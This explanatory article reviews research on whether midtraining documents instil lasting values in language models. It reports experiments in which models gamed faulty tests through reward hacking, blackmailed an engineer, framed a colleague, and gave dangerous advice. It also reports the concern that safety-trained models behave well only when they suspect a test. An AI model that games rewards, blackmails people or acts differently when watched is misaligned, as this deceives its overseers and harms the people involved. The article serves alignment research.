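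The averaging in the training loss explains why so few examples can matter so much. Suppose a model gives the profitable answer a probability of 7 per cent. Each of the 164 examples then has a loss of about 3.8 bits, and the model can remove most of it by switching to profit. Switching doesn't raise the loss on the other 8,028 examples, where both motives give the same answer. The documents can't counteract the switch because they are no longer in the batches. In this stage, the 164 examples are the only evidence of which motive is right, just as randomly placed coins in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels were the only evidence that the coin mattered.

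A further test suggests that the examples made the model more sensitive to price rather than replacing one rule with another. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's choice of crew cost than the cheapest crew. Without conflicting examples, the charter-trained model followed the charter at about the same rate whatever the price difference. After the 164 conflicting examples, it followed the charter much less often as the difference grew.

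An audit that relied on questioning the model would have missed this change. The researchers gave both versions of the charter-trained model a quiz on the rules, asked them how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas between following a rule and saving money. In one dilemma, a supplier is owed the next order under a fairness policy, but another supplier is cheaper. The version trained on the 164 examples did about as well on the quiz as the other version and endorsed following rules about as often, but it acted on the charter in only 13 per cent of assignments.

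Naming the charter and telling Gemma 3 27B to follow it made no significant difference to its behaviour, but listing the rules in the prompt did. The model could apply the rules when the prompt included them, so the failure was not due to a lack of basic ability.

### Two rules that never decided an example

Developers of real models can't demonstrate every behaviour they want. They hope a model will read a full description of good conduct in midtraining, see some of it demonstrated, and infer that the rest applies too. In the third stage, Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving out two of the charter's seven rules for choosing between crews: the limit of three voyages a week and the tie-break on deferrals. The documents covered all seven rules, but one of the other five always determined the choice in the examples.

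This time every example followed the charter, even when another crew was cheaper. Models with and without charter documents learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents were unnecessary for those. The table shows how often the models followed the charter in cases that depended on one of the other two rules.

| Model | Without charter documents | With charter documents |
|---|---|---|
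| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The paper calls this weak generalisation. After a rise of 34 points, which seems substantial, GLM-4.5-Air still breaks a written rule in almost half the cases where the rule matters, so it would be of little use as a dispatcher. Both results come from one training run per condition.

The result helps separate how often a rule appears in training from how much models rely on it, because the researchers balanced the documents across the rules. The models were trained on about as much text about the weekly limit as about the skill requirement, but they followed the weekly limit far less reliably. The main difference was that only the skill requirement had determined the right answer in examples from the last stage of training, so a model could ignore the weekly limit and still get every example right.

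Baines and colleagues found a more worrying result in a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4. The documents described eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and writing AND in capitals. They then fine-tuned the models only on programs in which four of the rules came up. The table shows how often the models followed the other four when a problem called for them.

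| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

The models lost rules that fine-tuning did not cover. They may have learned from the examples that Python 4 differs from ordinary Python in only four ways. Concern for animals might weaken for a similar reason. Another explanation of that loss is that an example weakens a value when the value could have affected the answer but didn't, but this doesn't fit the Python result. Any program that used "and" had to write it in capitals to pass the researchers' checks, and the capitals would have excluded the program from fine-tuning. The examples could therefore hardly have shown a model breaking this rule, yet all three models followed it less often after 1,024 examples than before, though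 the smallest declined only slightly, from a low starting point.

### Describing a rule and showing it at work

About half the ship documents contained a worked case. In one memo, four crews have each made 14 voyages that year and waited 18 days. An operator picks the crew with the lowest registry number, and the memo corrects this choice because another crew has more deferrals. The rest described the same rules and their purpose without following a case through to a decision.

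In one experiment on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers replaced all the worked cases with more description, keeping the number of tokens the same. They then fine-tuned the model on examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

| Midtraining | Choices that followed the charter |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 22% |
| Descriptions only | 37% |
| Descriptions and worked cases | 65% |

Descriptions alone produced about a third of the full effect. Pure description may contribute even less, because the descriptive documents could include brief illustrations. One explains that a crew with three deferrals comes before a crew with one, which is almost a worked case.

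The researchers also removed worked cases only for the two rules that never decided an example in fine-tuning. The documents then helped less with those rules in both larger models. The paper puts the reduction at "a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma 3 27B. These figures could mean either the share of the benefit that was lost or the share that remained.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of document train different predictions. A model can predict the next word of a description if it knows what people say about deferrals, but it has to compare the deferrals to predict which crew wins in a worked case, because the answer depends on them. Merely mentioning animal welfare more often might likewise teach a model to discuss the subject without changing the advice it gives a farmer.

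Explanations can still help. Kutasov and colleagues found that demonstrations of good behaviour worked much better when the responses also gave ethical reasons. The two results are compatible. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone in a transcript could be following any of many rules, or it might not have noticed the opportunity. A stated reason identifies the variable that decided the case, which rules out many of these possibilities. The most useful training text may be a case in which the variable changes the decision, with an explicit statement that it did.

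In one of their smaller tests, Baines and colleagues added phrases such as "Registry precedence preserved" to the answers in fine-tuning, and the models' choices hardly changed. This result counts against relying too heavily on reasons. But these were stock phrases attached to cases where both motives agreed, so they did little to explain why one crew won and another lost.

### Weaker effects under reinforcement learning

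Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy given answers, while reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and strengthens those that earn reward. Baines and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma 4 26B, using only cases where following the charter and seeking profit lead to the same choice. After ordinary fine-tuning, the charter-trained model followed the charter more often than its control by 34 percentage points according to the paper's text, or 20 according to its full table of results. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models preferred profit.

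When the researchers let the model reason before choosing, it often used the charter to narrow the choice, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Profit may have won because it was easier to apply. Finding the cheapest crew takes one comparison of totals, while the charter can require seven checks. If both methods earn the same reward, reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen the one the model already applies more reliably. While designing the task, the researchers found that models tended not to adopt the profit motive when price differences were small, so they widened the differences until the cheapest crew was easy to identify. The balance between the motives therefore depends partly on a design decision, and a harder price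 comparison might have favoured the charter.

### Experiments in which the effects lasted

Midtraining had more lasting effects in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues. But Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported their documents, whereas the 164 ship examples directly contradicted the documents in the ship experiment. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training environments encouraged it. The reinforcement learning in the ship experiment favoured neither motive but still weakened the documents' effect, as training on unrelated tasks did at OpenAI.

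In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested documents based on a model specification, a developer's statement of how a model should behave. In one experiment, the documents linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or American values. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to prefer cream cheese, and the models generalised towards whichever value the documents had linked to it.

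Baines and colleagues repeated this experiment with six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese examples, or simply made them favour affordability or America regardless. If T is how strongly a model expresses the value, they calculated

[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)].

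The first bracket is the effect of the documents on models that also trained on the cheese examples, and the second is their effect on models that did not. The result is positive only if the two kinds of training together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve results (six models and two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo scored +0.20 for affordability but +0.01 for America, while Llama scored −0.04 for affordability and +0.16 for America. The effect seems real but small, and hard to predict for a given model.

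Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested how willing an AI agent was to do more serious things, such as blackmail an engineer. They found midtraining made a model more robust to fine-tuning examples that opposed the specification. Baines and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-32B.

| Share of opposing examples | Misaligned behaviour without midtraining | Misaligned behaviour with midtraining |
|---|---|---|
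| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |

Midtraining clearly helped at both levels. But the 2 per cent of opposing examples raised the midtrained model's misbehaviour rate by 25 points and the other model's by 21, so midtraining helped by lowering the starting rate rather than by making the model more resistant to bad examples. The model without midtraining also had little room to get worse, since ordinary Qwen misbehaved 67 per cent of the time. With 20 per cent opposing examples, the midtrained model reached that same rate. A second model, Qwen3-32B, was more robust and returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the examples opposed the specification.

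The original paper reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5. However, that curve began at about 50 per cent misaligned behaviour, while another figure in the same paper showed 5 per cent for the same condition. Baines and colleagues tested the published model and measured 3 per cent, which supports the lower value. They had to reconstruct the training code and the opposing examples, which are not public, so some of the remaining difference could come from their reconstruction.

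The comparison also helps explain why 2 per cent of examples did so much damage in the ship experiment. The other 98 per cent showed nothing about either motive, whereas in the Qwen experiment they showed the model following the specification. Good distinguishing cases in the same training stage may protect a value better than documents from an earlier stage. But most of the effect of midtraining still disappeared when 10 per cent of the ship examples favoured the charter, 10 per cent favoured profit and the rest were neutral.

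Baines and colleagues point out that their post-training was much simpler than a commercial developer's. Their instruction tuning used about a tenth as many tokens as Olmo 3's full post-training, and it included no training on reasoning or human preferences. Most conditions had only one training run, and developers may have better, unpublished methods. The invented setting prevents the models from relying on prior knowledge of the charter, but it also means that nothing else in their training supports the charter. A value such as honesty appears throughout pretraining and post-training, so 164 examples might change it less.

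### Stated beliefs and later behaviour

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what a model says and what it learns from later training. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this sometimes develop emergent misalignment. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case, can stop the misbehaviour from spreading. They tested whether documents the model read beforehand could have the same effect.

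Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a way of helping developers find weaknesses. The model adopted this view, defending it in debates and rating its own hacks more favourably than the original model did. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded it for cheating.

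The researchers scored misbehaviour from 0 to 1, averaging ten measures that included blackmail and framing a colleague for fraud. Across training runs, models that learned to hack without reading the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents appear to have worsened the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting kept scores about as low as those of models that never learned to hack. Part of the gap between models with and without the documents existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model behave worse in the blackmail test. The gap remained when the researchers left that test out.

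The same method worked for a different belief. Another set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents reasoned this way about moral questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override one already established in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and other bad behaviour. Both sets of documents were mainly descriptive, so the lack of demonstrations can't easily explain why only one failed.

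This conclusion rests on one model, one set of programming problems and two beliefs that differ in many respects. Hundreds of millions of tokens are also far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining, so training on more might succeed. But the study adds to the evidence that a model's endorsement of a principle is a poor predictor of how later training will affect it.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to create a new association instead. They invented a marker with no previous meaning and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only when the marker is present. Most of the documents showed an exchange and then explained it. The researchers then trained the model to give dangerous advice, with the marker in every prompt, and tested it without the marker. It gave dangerous advice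 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model given the same prompts but not midtrained on the documents. The rate of other kinds of misbehaviour was 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the model without the documents.

This is better evidence that midtraining can limit what a model learns from bad examples. But the method did no better than inoculation prompting, and the result did not hold reliably for models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that merely resembled the training prompts also brought back some of the misbehaviour.

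### Training on more kinds of situation

If a model relies mainly on the variables that determined outcomes in its training cases, developers could train it on more kinds of cases. Supporters of this approach want training to include the most important decisions, such as whether to evade human control or how the model should reason about its own goals, instead of hoping that good behaviour in a chatbot will extend to them. They would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording and length of a request, so that the model doesn't tie good behaviour to one kind of setting.

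Some evidence supports them. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to training conversations about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour as an agent improved faster than with the plain conversations. The team had more success with conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas the training had not covered.

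Critics reply that strange, high-stakes scenarios look like tests. A model trained on many of them may learn to behave well when it suspects a test, which would improve its scores without making it safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. Anthropic trained it on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Some critics believe the training also made it more likely to notice when it was being tested. The success of the advice conversations suggests that training on ordinary-looking cases might avoid part of this problem.

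A second objection is that nobody knows which differences between situations affect a language model's behavior. Requests can vary in so many ways that a fixed number of examples spread across all of them will leave most combinations without any. Training for honesty could also teach the model something narrower than developers intend, such as being honest only when someone can check.

Lessons about values can also conflict with other training. A developer might teach a model to reason that it would never seek power, while other tasks reward it for gaining every advantage it can. A capable model could notice the contradiction and resolve it in favour of the larger body of training. The ship experiment suggests that even without such reasoning, a few tasks that reward the wrong motive could outweigh the lesson. Developers would therefore have to add new scenarios and also check their ordinary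 coding and business tasks for cases that contradict the values they want to teach.
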